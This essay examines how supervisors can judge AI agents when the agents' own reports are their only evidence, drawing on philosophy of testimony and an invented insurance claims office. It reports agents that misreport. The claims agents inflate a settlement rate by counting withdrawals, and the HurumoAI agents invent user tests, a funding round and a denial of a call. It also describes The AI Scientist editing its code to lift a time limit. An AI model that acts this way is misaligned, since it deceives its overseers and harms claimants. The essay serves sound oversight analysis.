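# Supervisors who depend on the supervised AI system for their understanding of its domain

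## Directing agents whose reports are the only view of their work

An AI agent is software built around a language model that takes a goal in plain language, works out steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment system. Unlike a chatbot, which replies and waits, an agent can work for hours, through hundreds of steps that nobody watches, and then write a summary of what it did. Such systems came into daily use in 2025 and 2026. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data Society, Passi and Singh (2026) point out that people who use agents hand over discretion about how to do the job as well as the labour.

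When an AI agent does the work, somebody still has to choose the goal and later decide whether it was the right one. To do that, they need to know what is going on, and they increasingly learn this from the agent's own reports. Philosophers and economists have long asked how much people can know, and how well they can judge, when they depend on a witness, an expert or a hired manager for information, and the same questions now apply to AI agents.

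The *supervisor* is the person or body that sets an agent's goals and may change them (economists say "principal"). The *agent* is the AI system that does multi-step work towards those goals, alone or with other agents. Its *domain* is the part of the world that its work and goals concern, such as a codebase or a claims office. A *report* is any account the agent writes of its work or its domain, including a monthly summary, an explanation, or the answer to a follow-up question. The *execution log* is a record of each action, written as it happens by the software around the agent rather than by the agent itself (this file opened at 10:02, that email sent at 10:03).

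A supervisor is in *sole-source dependence* when their only evidence about the domain is what the supervised agents report. The supervisor can still give orders, and the agents still act on them, but every fact behind an order comes from the agents that will receive it.

Supervisors probably rarely depend entirely on the agent's reports, since most hear the occasional complaint or remember how things ran last year. Many come close, though, even when an execution log exists. A log gives supervisors no evidence if they never open it, and asking the agent to summarise it just produces another report. Passi and Singh list four things that effective oversight needs: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. They complain that designers provide pause buttons and approval prompts, which serve intervention,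 to people who cannot see enough to know when to use them.

### An invented claims office

In an invented example, a claims director at an insurer has AI agents that handle 10,000 claims a month under the goal "settle 90% within five days". They read each claim, ask the policyholder for documents, pay or refuse the claim, and close the file. At the end of the month, they write a report that gives the figure as 92%.

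The 92% figure represents 9,200 of the 10,000 claims the goal covers. The agents closed 1,500 of those 9,200 as withdrawn, after repeatedly asking the policyholders for documents until they gave up. Nobody settled these claims, but they still count toward the 10,000, so the true figure is 7,700 claims, or 77%. This is 13 points below the 90% goal instead of 2 points above it.

The report need not contain an outright lie. The agents did close 9,200 files in five days, and perhaps the case software counts every closed file as settled. The director reads 92% and might sensibly raise the target to 95%, giving the agents a stricter order based on a figure they reported themselves. A few phone calls to former claimants or a count of the payments that left the bank would have exposed the problem, but in this example the director has only the report.

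### Why expertise does not cure it

The director's main problem is that they cannot see the work, and even a skilled director would have it. A hospital administrator may have to take the radiologist's word because they cannot read a scan. A director who had handled claims by hand for twenty years could open one of the 1,500 files and see at once that a fourth request for the same document is a way of wearing a claimant down, but the report offers only a percentage and no files to open. Skill does help a little. A veteran may find 92% suspiciously high, or think to ask how many claims ended as withdrawn, though the answer would still come from the agents.

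Passi and Singh did their fieldwork with skilled supervisors, the biologists and computer scientists of a computational biology laboratory. They give coding agents ordinary lab work, such as running an analysis or plotting a result, and let them work unattended. Afterwards the scientists check the traces and logs as well as the outputs, because an agent can appear to finish a task when it took a shortcut or used misaligned data. Their expertise helps because they have this material to examine. Passi and Singh also describe The AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments exceeded the time limit its developers had set, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. A specialist who saw only the finished result might well have missed this.

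The director's problem is also distinct from model opacity, which means that nobody can fully follow how a language model arrives at its output. Managers cannot see into a clerk's head either, but they manage clerks by looking at files and payments. Bank records would give the director the 77% figure even if the model stayed opaque. A tool that exposed the model's internal workings would be useful, and it might even show that the model counts withdrawals as settlements. But it would mainly provide evidence about the agent, and the director would still have to infer the state of the claims office from that evidence.

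### HurumoAI

In the summer of 2025, Evan Ratliff, a journalist who had once run a software start-up, began building a company whose other founders and staff were all AI agents. He recorded the attempt for the second season of his podcast, Shell Game. The company, HurumoAI, had five agents: Kyle Law as chief executive, Megan Flores for sales and marketing, Ash as chief of technology and product, Jennifer for personnel and Tyler as a junior salesman. They could make phone calls, send email, post on Slack and hold meetings with one another. Maty Bohacek, a Stanford undergraduate who does AI research, helped Ratliff connect the various platforms. The company's product was Sloth Surf, an app that sends an agent to waste time on the internet for the user and sends back a summary.

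In Shell Game's *Minimum Viable Company* (2025), Kyle's reports to Ratliff were unreliable even before there was much work to report. Early on, Kyle agreed to write a short market study, with charts if they would help, but never delivered it. Kyle could not produce documents at that stage and did not tell Ratliff.

The fullest example is a phone call in Shell Game's *The Startup Chronicles* (2025). Ratliff had begun using calendar entries to make the agents check in with each other, and one day Ash called him with an update on Sloth Surf. Ash said that user testing had finished the previous Friday with very positive feedback, and that a colleague named Alex had improved mobile performance by about 40% in one day. Ash also said that the back end, the part of the app that runs on a server, was solid again after repairs. Megan would send a detailed testing report by the end of the day, and Sarah's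 marketing materials needed review by Thursday.

None of this had happened. The app had no back end and no test users, and neither Alex nor Sarah existed. But the account sounded like a progress report, with names, a percentage, a deadline and a recent setback, so someone who had only the call to go on would have had little reason to doubt it.

Ratliff knew the update was false because he had created every agent himself and was close enough to the product to know that there was nothing yet to test. When he objected, Ash withdrew the update, admitted to having no current information about the app and offered to get some. Ash then emailed an apology without being told to. But Ash retracted the update only after Ratliff objected, and Ratliff based his objection on facts he had not learned from Ash.

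Ratliff caught another made-up claim the same way. In Shell Game's *This is Law* (2025), he was trying out voices for Kyle and asked about the company's history. Kyle's answer included a funding round of about $1.2 million, but Ratliff, one of the founders, did not remember any such funding.

The agents' memory preserved these inventions and reinforced them. As Ratliff explains in Shell Game's *Outdoor Debugging* (2025), an incoming email or message would trigger an agent, which consulted its memory, took whatever action seemed necessary, replied, and then added a summary of the interaction to the memory. This memory was an ordinary Google document. It resembled an execution log, but it recorded what the agents had said as well as what they had done. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff described how Kyle, when asked about its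 background, once claimed a degree from Stanford and two earlier start-ups, none of which was in its instructions. The answer was added to the document. In later conversations Kyle drew on the document and repeated the story as fact, which added another entry supporting it. By early 2026 the document was about 300 pages long. Ratliff's examples of this loop are mostly biographical, but the set-up would have treated an invented user test the same way.

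According to Ratliff, the documents that made up Ash's memory also contained the real state of the project, but the model failed to retrieve it. Bohacek attributed this to all the memories going into one giant prompt, and said that nobody really understands how a model picks out what matters from so much text.

Ratliff told the agents in their prompts to state only facts that were in their memory, but they kept inventing things. Perfect obedience would not have helped much with Kyle, whose memory already contained false entries. Ratliff also corrected the memories by hand, and made a note to record in Kyle's that the company had raised nothing. By Ratliff's account, stored inventions stayed until he edited or deleted them, so *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) slightly overstates the problem when it describes them as permanent. He said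 in Pioneers of AI's *Can an AI agent be your CEO?* that writing a mistake into an agent's memory, with an order not to repeat it, "sort of works". Every such correction depends on the supervisor knowing that the entry is false.

Bohacek wrote a script that capped the number of turns each agent could take in a meeting. Ratliff's joke about a company outing had set off more than 150 messages in two hours and used up $30 of credit. The cap stopped the chatter but did not make the agents' reports more truthful.

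Programming went better. Once the agent platform added coding to its tools, Ash could produce the whole code for the app in minutes. Ratliff tested and improved that code in Cursor, a programming tool, and Bohacek got it running on the internet. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that code either works or doesn't, and that you can test it. He could therefore check the code himself instead of relying on Ash's account of it. By the end he had given up on the idea of agents as employees. He told Pioneers of AI that companies should use them only to supply skills to people who have the experience to judge the result.

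In an interview for Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff guessed that about 10% of what the agents told him was made up. His guess is much weaker evidence than the rates of misreporting that researchers have since measured. It is also biased low, because he could only count the fabrications he recognised.

Ratliff was never in full sole-source dependence, which is why his case is so well documented. He could not have written the app himself, and neither he nor Bohacek could say how the model chose what to draw from memory. He still caught Ash because the company was tiny and he had his own evidence about it. The veteran claims director has far more skill but would miss 1,500 claims.

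Even in so small a company, Ratliff did not see everything that happened. One Sunday night Kyle, an AI agent, telephoned a job candidate who was expecting an interview the next morning and began interviewing her. She wrote to ask whether the call was genuine, and Kyle replied that the caller had been somebody else. Ratliff had not been watching, and he learned what had happened from Kyle itself, which alerted the whole company seconds after sending the denial. He told Kyle to write to her again, admit to having made the call, apologise and cancel the interview. Kyle's second message apologised, but it said only that the caller had turned out, on further review, to be an AI agent.

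At HurumoAI, the closest case to a supervisor seeing the work only through reports was one in which an AI agent supervised a human. Ratliff hired an intern, Julia, to handle social media under the agent Megan. Megan often lost track of what it had assigned and could not reliably check whether the work existed. Ratliff told Pioneers of AI that when Julia reported a task as done, Megan was delighted, even when it then failed to find the work. Because Julia dealt only with the agents, Ratliff never learned whether she was taking advantage, and he kept paying the bills.

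## Knowing through a single source, and understanding what it says

People learn most of what they know from others, and philosophers call this source of belief *testimony*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses the term for any case in which one person tells another something. Whether an AI agent can testify in the full sense is debatable, but a supervisor who believes its report has the same problem as any other hearer. Speakers lie, make mistakes and express themselves badly, which raises the question of why a hearer should believe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this the Vulnerability Problem.

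### Good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) began by noting how many things he believed without having the evidence himself. He believed, for example, that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine how to get the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, and he did not think this made him irrational.

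Hardwig's account rests on the principle that if person B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe a claim, then B has good reasons to believe it too. He argues that this holds even if only A has evidence for the claim and B could never carry out A's inquiry, judge its quality or follow its results.

When B believes a claim on A's word, B's reasons are odd because they are about A rather than the claim itself. If a patient learns that their doctor has read a drug's trials, the case for the drug gets no stronger, since the trials already existed. A chain of people who rely on one another also has to end with someone who has examined the evidence. So B needs evidence that A has done the inquiry needed to settle the question.

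Depending on a single source therefore does not by itself make a supervisor unreasonable. The claims director could reasonably believe the 92% figure if there were reason to think that the agents had found out how many claims ended in a settlement. The agents' handling of all 10,000 claims does not provide that reason. Nobody was better placed to know, but they had only counted closed files. Ash was also well placed to know about HurumoAI's user tests, as its chief of technology and product, but it described tests that had never happened.

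Hardwig argues that a layman can check very little about an expert. A patient might expose an obvious quack by asking the right questions, but he would generally need to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion that his doctor was incompetent. He could sensibly ask other doctors, but then he would be relying on them.

### Trust by default, or trust on evidence

Philosophers disagree about what justifies B in trusting A. *Reductionists* hold that trust in a speaker must rest on ordinary evidence, such as having checked what this speaker or similar speakers said and found it right. Their opponents reply that nobody has checked more than a small fraction of what other people have told them. They hold that a hearer may believe a speaker by default, unless the hearer has a reason not to, which philosophers call a *defeater*.

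*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) describes two versions of the default view. Tyler Burge holds that people may accept what others present to them as true, if they understand it and have no stronger reason to reject it. Richard Foley thinks it is reasonable to let others influence us even when we know nothing about their reliability. Goldman is not sure that anyone needs such a principle. A small child can see that a speaker is looking at the cat or toy they are talking about, and may infer from many such cases that people mostly talk about things they are in a position to know.

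Reductionists would ask the director for grounds that do not come from the reports. The director has no independent evidence about the claims office, but may have some about the agents, such as their results at another insurer or in the developer's tests. A reductionist could accept these results as some evidence, but would want to know whether they show that the agents report accurately or only that they process claims well.

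Defenders of default trust would let the director believe the 92% until a defeater turned up. In an example of Goldman's, a driver sits in a parked car with eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the make and colour of the passing traffic. The driver may believe these descriptions until they open their eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The director has no similar way to check. Almost any defeater about this month's claims would have to come through the agents, so the director would probably hear of none whether the figure was right or wrong. Default trust seems reasonable in ordinary life partly because a false statement tends to be exposed sooner or later, as when a neighbour saw otherwise or a train fails to arrive. Relying on a sole source removes most of those chances to discover an error. Defenders of default trust may still count the director's belief as justified,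 but this gives little assurance that the belief is true.

Hazlett explains in *Understanding and Testimony* that even the more permissive theorists expect a hearer to watch for signs of unreliability or insincerity in the circumstances, manner and content of what the speaker says. Ash's invented update showed that an agent's manner provides few such signs. The circumstances are more useful, because a director who has heard of cases like HurumoAI has a general reason to be cautious about agents' reports, though this doesn't help them identify which report to doubt.

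### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman leaves the dispute about default trust unsettled, since both camps can agree that evidence about a speaker strengthens or weakens a hearer's grounds for belief. He asks what evidence a novice could get when two experts disagree and the novice cannot judge the subject matter. He lists five kinds: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. A supervisor whose only source is the agent has no second expert to compare it with, and must decide whether to believe the agent and how firmly.

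**Arguments.** A hearer can assess an expert's argument directly by checking whether its premises are true and support the conclusion. Goldman thinks novices can seldom do this because many of the premises are *esoteric*, meaning that the novice can't tell whether they are true. Whether a statement is esoteric depends partly on what evidence the hearer has. Without the files, a veteran director can't tell the status of the 1,500 withdrawn claims any better than a beginner can.

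Goldman also describes an indirect use of arguments. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, a novice who cannot follow the details may still infer that the first knows more. This inference requires an opponent who raises objections. The director can raise them by asking hard questions, but as Hardwig observes, a layman has to rely on the expert to say whether an objection is any good. Goldman warns that quick and smooth answers are poor evidence even among people, because coaching can produce them. They are worse evidence from a language model, which can write fluently about tests that nobody ran. The director can still check the report for internal consistency without help, and could catch the discrepancy if it gave 9,200 settlements on one page and 7,700 payments and refusals on another.

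**Agreement of others.** The director might ask a second agent whether the first is right. Goldman uses probability theory to show when this helps. Suppose the director thinks it as likely as not that the office met its 90% goal. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the first agent would report success with probability 0.9 if the office had met the goal and 0.3 if it had not. A report of success is then three times as likely if the office met the goal, so the director's confidence should rise from 50% to 75%.

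Now the second agent reads the first agent's report and endorses it. If it would do so with probability 0.8 whether or not the claim is true, the two endorsements together are 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 likely if the claim is true and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 likely if it is false. The ratio is still three, and the director should stay at 75%. Goldman calls such a second believer a *non-discriminating reflector*, and a hundred of them would add nothing. A guru's devoted followers are like this, as are people passing on a rumour. Writing X for the first source's belief, Y for the second's and H for the claim, the second source adds support only if

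P(Y | X and H) > P(Y | X and not-H).

The second source's agreement supports the first only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when it is wrong. A clerk who counted payments and refusals might confirm a true figure with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.1. The clerk's confirmation would then multiply the odds that the figure is true by eight and raise the director's confidence to 96%.

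Agreement among several agents in the same office can still count as evidence, but only if they get their facts from partly separate sources. If they all read the same case software, and it counts every closed file as a settlement, they will all report a settlement rate of 92%.

A supervisor whose only source on the claims office is the AI agent can still get evidence about the agent from its credentials, since other people may have tested it and other firms may have used it. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because an examiner who passes a candidate is satisfied that the candidate has mastered the accepted methods and facts. Because credentials are evidence about the agent rather than the claims office, they may show that this sort of agent can process a claim and describe the result correctly, but not whether this agent did so in March.

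**Interests and biases.** Goldman regards an expert's interests as one of the easier things for a novice to discover. He cites a 1999 comparison by Mark Friedberg and others of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The director can see without such research that the agents are, in effect, marking their own work. The agents draw no salary and may want nothing, but their training can still bias what they write towards what readers approve of.

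Evidence of bias is still fully available with a single source, but it can only lower trust. Goldman's novice can turn from the biased expert to the unbiased one, and Hardwig likewise accepts that a layman can be justified in refusing to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome. Hardwig adds that bias matters less among peers, who can test an argument on its merits and will detect the bias. The director has no second expert and is not a peer with access to the files. They can suspect that 92% is too high, but they cannot work out the 77% figure from suspicion alone.

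Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. Few people in 2001 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. Similarly, a person who cannot repair an air conditioner can feel whether the repair worked.

Judging an agent by its track record requires outcomes that the novice can eventually see for themselves. Some of an agent's work produces such outcomes, such as the app that Ash coded and Evan Ratliff could run. But when an insurance claim is settled, the policyholder, not the director, sees the money arrive. A track record compiled from the agents' own earlier reports would be circular. Success at one kind of task also does not show that an agent is reliable at another, so Ash's working code was no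 reason to believe what Ash said about the user tests.

### Knowing the figure and understanding the office

If the 92% figure were true, the agents would have properly settled 9,200 claims in five days. The director, given decent grounds for trusting the agents, would then know the figure but might not understand it.

Hardwig raised a similar question about whether someone can know something he does not understand. In his example, a leading physicist tells him that a quark is a fundamental particle. He checks the physicist's credentials and finds them unsurpassed, but he has no idea what a quark is. Hardwig left readers to choose between accepting that people can know things in this second-hand way and saying that only the community of physicists, as a whole, knows them.

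Many philosophers think understanding requires grasping how things depend on one another. Hazlett lists the abilities they associate with it: giving and following explanations, drawing conclusions about similar cases, and saying what would have been different if something else had changed. In one standard example, a person knows that faulty wiring burned a house down but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Some philosophers say this person knows why the house burned down without understanding why. Hazlett doubts that ordinary speech separates knowing why from understanding why so neatly, but he accepts that the person is missing something.

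The director lacks the same understanding. After reading the report, they can repeat the 92%, put it in a slide and compare it with the goal, but they can't explain why it is 92% rather than 80%. They don't know whether a storm that damaged 2,000 roofs would lower it, or whether the remaining 8% are slow because they are complicated or because someone is on holiday.

In the original example, 1,500 of the 9,200 closed files are withdrawals. The settlement figure would fall to 77% if the case software stopped counting withdrawals as settlements. It would probably also fall if policyholders became more patient, because some of those who now give up would still be answering requests for documents after the fifth day. Anyone who understood the office could have predicted both changes, and would have seen that the figure partly measures how quickly policyholders give up.

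### Whether a report can pass on understanding

Perhaps the director only needs a better report, with reasons as well as results. Language models are good at producing these and will answer as many questions as the director asks. Whether that could give the director understanding depends on whether testimony can pass on understanding in the way that it passes on knowledge of facts. Hazlett calls those who deny this pessimists, among them Alison Hills and Linda Zagzebski, and those who accept it optimists, among them Paulina Sliwa, Kenneth Boyd, Stephen Grimm and Hazlett himself.

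One pessimist argument is that understanding is an achievement that each person must manage alone. Optimists reply that understanding is sometimes easy, as when somebody comes home to a shredded pillow and a dog chewing a scrap of it, and understands at once what happened. They add that believing a speaker also takes work, since the hearer must grasp what the speaker means and judge whether to trust them.

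A second argument is that understanding involves abilities, which one person can't give another just by telling them something. Zagzebski describes understanding as a state that people reach by learning an art or skill, and Hills says that the abilities it involves come from practice. Hazlett answers that these abilities are a result of understanding, not part of it. For example, people can predict the effect of a climate policy because they understand why the climate is changing. He also denies that abilities always need practice. A cook can tell a beginner to judge a steak's doneness by comparing its firmness with that of the base of the thumb, and the beginner will get it right the first time.

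Zagzebski also argues that understanding means seeing how parts fit into a whole, often with the help of a map, graph or model, whereas testimony passes on one statement at a time. Hazlett thinks this view of testimony is too simple, because people also explain things to each other with comparisons, questions and objections. For example, Hitchcock is said to have explained suspense by contrasting a bomb that suddenly explodes under a table with one that does not go off.

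The optimists seem right that ordinary explanation can pass on understanding, as teachers presumably do. But this helps the director less than it seems to, because understanding acquired this way depends on the source as much as any bare fact does. Hazlett argues that explanations can count as testimony because the hearer accepts them only while the speaker seems credible, may refer doubters back to the speaker for the ultimate grounds, and may blame the speaker if the explanation turns out wrong. If the agents explained that claims move fast because most are small, the director would have a coherent picture of the office that was false in the most important respect.

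An explanation gives a supervisor more to test than the 92% figure alone. If claims were processed quickly because they were small, processing should be slower in a month of large claims, and the director could watch for that. But if the director learns next month's speed from the same agents, the test can show only whether the agents are consistent.

Hazlett sets moral questions aside, but the director's goal raises the question of whether it is acceptable to wear claimants down for the sake of speed. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) surveys explanations of why it might be wrong to rely on someone else's word about moral questions, including the idea that people should gain and use their own moral understanding. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a reply to Hills's position, grants that testimony yields at most knowledge, not understanding, but denies that a hearer would understand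 more by disregarding reliable testimony. That seems right about reports generally. A director who disregarded the report would understand the claims office no better and might know less. However, the reply assumes that the testimony is reliable, which the director cannot establish.

### When clarity ends the inquiry

A director who noticed that they did not understand the office might find out more. Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, explains why they might not notice. Nobody has time to investigate everything fully, so people need a quick way to decide when they have thought about something enough. Nguyen suggests that they often go by feeling, continuing while they feel confused and stopping when the matter seems clear.

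People can feel that they understand something when they don't. Nguyen cites research showing that people more readily believe ideas that are familiar, or that they read in a more legible typeface. Real understanding brings what he calls *cognitive facility*, the ability to sort new cases quickly, see connections, and produce and communicate explanations. A system that made these tasks feel easy could therefore give its users a sense of understanding whether or not the system was accurate.

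Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, but the one closest to the claims office is a university where he once taught. Departments there had to turn evidence of students' learning into scores. A good result on a multiple-choice test counted towards a learning outcome such as critical thinking, and the database automatically carried that result up to the department, the college and the university's core values. Nguyen could see exactly how his class supported the university's mission, and could justify it in terms that every administrator would recognise. Yet such scores leave out much of what makes an education good. Drawing on the historian Theodore Porter, he explains that turning a rich description into a number strips out context, which makes the number easy to move around and combine with others.

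The 92% is a number of this kind. The director can compare it with the 90% goal, plot it against last month's figure and send it to the board, where everyone will know what to do with it. All of this works and feels like managing a claims office, but none of it prompts the director to ask what happened to the people who made the claims. A messier report, with 1,500 files under a heading such as "closed, other", might have been more useful because it would have puzzled the director.

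This can happen without anyone intending it. Nguyen notes that institutions adopt metrics for good reasons, including fairness and efficiency, but that these metrics can still lead people to stop inquiring too early. He also argues that fluency makes a source seem more expert, which is relevant to agents because they rarely write unclear sentences. He presents the link between clarity and stopping inquiry as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. Experiments on how people review agents' explanations now provide some evidence on it.

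Nguyen's remedy is to distrust ideas that are too easy to accept, much as people have learned to distrust snacks that taste too good. That may help against propaganda, which tends to read more smoothly than honest writing. It will probably help less with agents' reports, because the accurate ones read as smoothly as the inaccurate ones. A director who investigated every clear report would investigate all of them, and would save little work by having agents.

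### The case for dependence

The best reply to all this is that everybody already relies on others' knowledge in this way, and much of what modern societies do well depends on it. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different places then analysed it, measuring 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they were looking for. William Bugg, one of the physicists, told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment. Hardwig adds that many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper, and that anybody working alone would have finished long after the result was obsolete. Governments rely on others' knowledge too. A finance minister cannot personally count the unemployed, and one who insisted on understanding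 every figure would never produce a budget.

Hardwig concludes that a person who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder, less tested and less rational beliefs than one who deferred to others. By the same reasoning, the director's alternative to the agents' report is a guess, since theAI agents have handled 10,000 claims and the director has handled none. If the agents are usually right, a director who ignores them will usually do worse. This is a good argument, and complaints about lost independence do not refute it. But it depends on the source usually being right, and science and government have arrangements that help to keep that true.

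Scientists have rivals who may check their results or improve on them. Bugg expected another group to use a new technique to get considerably better results within about three years. Hardwig notes that researchers seldom repeat each other's experiments, but they do when a result is important and seems suspicious. Goldman thinks a novice may reasonably give weight to agreement among scientists if there is reason to expect them to criticise one another. The minister who cannot count the unemployed also benefits from critics who want to find mistakes, such as opposition parties, newspapers and economists.

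Governments also often separate doing the work from measuring it. In many countries a statistical office estimates unemployment, and other departments run the programmes meant to reduce it. Auditors examine accounts that they did not prepare. The physicists reported on their own experiment, but this was acceptable because competent rivals could run another. When a public body grades its own performance and nobody else can check the grades, people tend to distrust them, with good reason.

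The claims office has neither protection. The agents that closed the files also counted them, and no other insurer, journalist or department is trying to work out the same number. The problem comes from how the insurer set things up rather than from AI, and a firm that let a human team report on itself unchecked would have much the same trouble.

Managers of human teams can also draw on an understanding they share with their subordinates. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues observe that delegation among people relies on this understanding, which a manager can check in conversation by asking whether a subordinate sees why something matters. The manager can then correct any misreading. A subordinate also brings professional training and a feel for the organisation. They argue that none of this is reliably available with an AI agent, and that a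 good answer in conversation does not guarantee a change in how the agent behaves. A claims handler who had absorbed the trade's sense of fair dealing might have balked at a fourth request for the same document, or at least mentioned it in conversation.

Baum and colleagues propose that the supervisor write down the rules, values and conditions for calling in a human before the agent starts, and inspect the logs and the system's justifications afterwards. A rule against asking for the same document four times would have helped the claimants if somebody had thought of it in advance. The director would have to read the logs to learn whether the agents had followed it, because the justifications are only more reports from the agents.

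## Using an agent's reports to judge its reports

A director who begins to doubt the 92% figure will probably ask the agents about it first, because they answer in seconds and have handled every claim. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought it ridiculous to check a man's honesty this way, by asking him whether he is honest. *Epistemic Circularity*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the man would say yes whether or not he was honest.

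Asking the agents is a *circular check*, a test of an agent's reliability that uses evidence from that agent. Hardly anyone would fall for Reid's version, but some circular checks look like ordinary diligence, such as comparing this month's report with last month's, or asking for a breakdown of a figure and checking that it adds up.

### Alston's goldfinch

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, named this kind of reasoning. He imagined someone trying to show that the senses are reliable by pointing to their record. One person believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and another looks and sees it. Enough such cases might show that perception is right 97% of the time. But the second person also relied on sight, and a camera would not avoid the problem, because somebody would have to look at the photographs.

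An argument is *epistemically circular* if it defends the reliability of a source with premises that rest on the same source. This argument for the reliability of the senses is an example. People accept its premises, which are about goldfinches and the like, only because they already trust their senses in practice, even if they have never put that trust into words. The claim that the senses are reliable is not itself one of the premises.

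Alston observed that such an argument cannot rationally persuade anyone who really doubts the source, because that person will also doubt the premises. This is a problem for the director, who consulted the agents because of a doubt.

### The driver who never used a dipstick

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver called Roxanne, and Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* sets out her reasoning step by step. Her fuel gauge is accurate, but she has never checked it and has no reason to think it is accurate. One day the gauge reads full, so she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge and the tank agree. Another day it reads a quarter, and she notes that they agree again. After many days she has a perfect record of agreement and concludes that the gauge is reliable. But she has never measured the fuel any other way, so she has only compared the gauge with itself. Philosophers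 call this *bootstrapping*.

The director can do the same with monthly reports:

1. March's report gives the settlement rate as 92%.
2. April's report includes a table of earlier months, with March at 92%. The director believes it, and so believes that the office settled 92% of claims in March.
3. The March figure matches what the director now believes about March, so the director counts March's report as correct.
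4. By the following March, twelve reports have passed this check and none has failed. The director concludes that the agents report accurately.

The office actually settled 77% of claims in March. April's table repeats the 92% figure because the agents count closed files the same way every month. The director's procedure is slightly better than Roxanne's because it compares two reports, which could disagree. But their agreement shows only that the agents are consistent.

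Philosophers dispute which step is at fault. Some accept Roxanne's record and object only to the general conclusion she draws from it. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that she went wrong at the start, when she took the readings as true. If a gauge gave one of five possible readings at random, it would have about one chance in ten million of being right ten days running. So if Roxanne were entitled to believe ten readings, she would also be entitled to conclude that the gauge works. She plainly isn't, so she wasn't entitled to believe the readings either. By this argument, the director does no harm by keeping a table of past reports, and the mistake was treating April's report as the truth about March in step 2.

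Barnett proposes that, in the ordinary case, people should believe a source only as firmly as they expect it to be reliable. Suppose a source that answers yes or no is equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing. Confidence in any one answer should then be ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. Anyone who is more confident than that in all its answers is treating the source as more reliable than they had reason to think it was. A director can easily make this mistake by presenting the agents' new figure to the board as fact each month, even though they might admit to some doubt about the agents if asked.

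Stewart Cohen called the wider problem *easy knowledge* in 2002. In his example, his son wants a red table and worries that the one in the shop may be a white table under red light. Cohen replies that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red light. Each step seems to follow, but nobody has checked the lighting. The director would be making the same argument by reasoning that the office settled 92% of claims and the report gives 92%, so the report is not inflated. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen thinks any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable will make knowledge this easy to get.

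Even a director with good outside reasons to trust the agents gains no further reason to trust them by bootstrapping. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, discusses Jonathan Weisberg's example of a woman who knows that her newspaper is reliable. She reads the first sentence, believes it, counts it as a success for the paper, and becomes slightly more confident that the second sentence will be true. Weisberg and Cohen agree that even this slight increase in confidence is unjustified. Cohen argues that she had just as much reason to think the first sentence true before she opened the paper. By reading it, she learned what the sentence was but nothing about the paper's accuracy. Likewise, a director who trusts the agents because of a developer's tests should trust them just as much after reading March's report as before.

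### What a confirmation is worth

The value of a check depends on how likely the agents are to pass it if their reports are wrong. Suppose the director puts the probability that the reports are reliable at 0.80, based on the developer's tests and other insurers' experience. The director then asks the agents to go over March's figures and confirm them.

Reliable agents would do so with probability 0.98, since even they might stumble over a file and come back with a different total. Unreliable agents would do so with probability 0.95, because if they counted withdrawals as settlements the first time, they would almost certainly do it again. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the director's new belief:

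(0.80 × 0.98) / (0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.784 / 0.974 ≈ 0.805

The confirmation is worth half a percentage point.

Suppose the director instead telephones five people chosen at random from the 9,200 whose claims the report counts as settled. If the reports are reliable, there is a 0.98 probability that all five will say the insurer paid or refused their claim (somebody may misremember). If 1,500 of the 9,200 really gave up, five calls would miss all of them with probability about 0.41, rounded here to 0.40. If all five confirm the report, the director's belief that the reports are reliable rises to 0.784 / 0.864, or about 0.907. If any of the five says they gave up, it falls to about 0.12.

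A director who wanted more assurance might ask the agents to confirm the figures ten times. If each answer were independent evidence, ten confirmations would raise the belief to 0.845, and it would take 29 to match the five phone calls.

But the answers are not independent, because the agents consult the same case software each time. If the same error recurs every time, the other nine answers add almost no evidence to the first, so the director's belief should stay at about 0.805 rather than rise to 0.845, which would count one answer ten times.

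A confirmation raises the director's belief only slightly because the agents were so unlikely to fail the check. Failing to confirm the figures would have lowered the belief from 0.80 to about 0.62, but the chance of that was only 2.6%. The possible gains and losses cancel out on average, so a check that the agents are very unlikely to fail can raise the belief very little when they pass. As with Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors, a test provides no evidence if the source would pass it either way.

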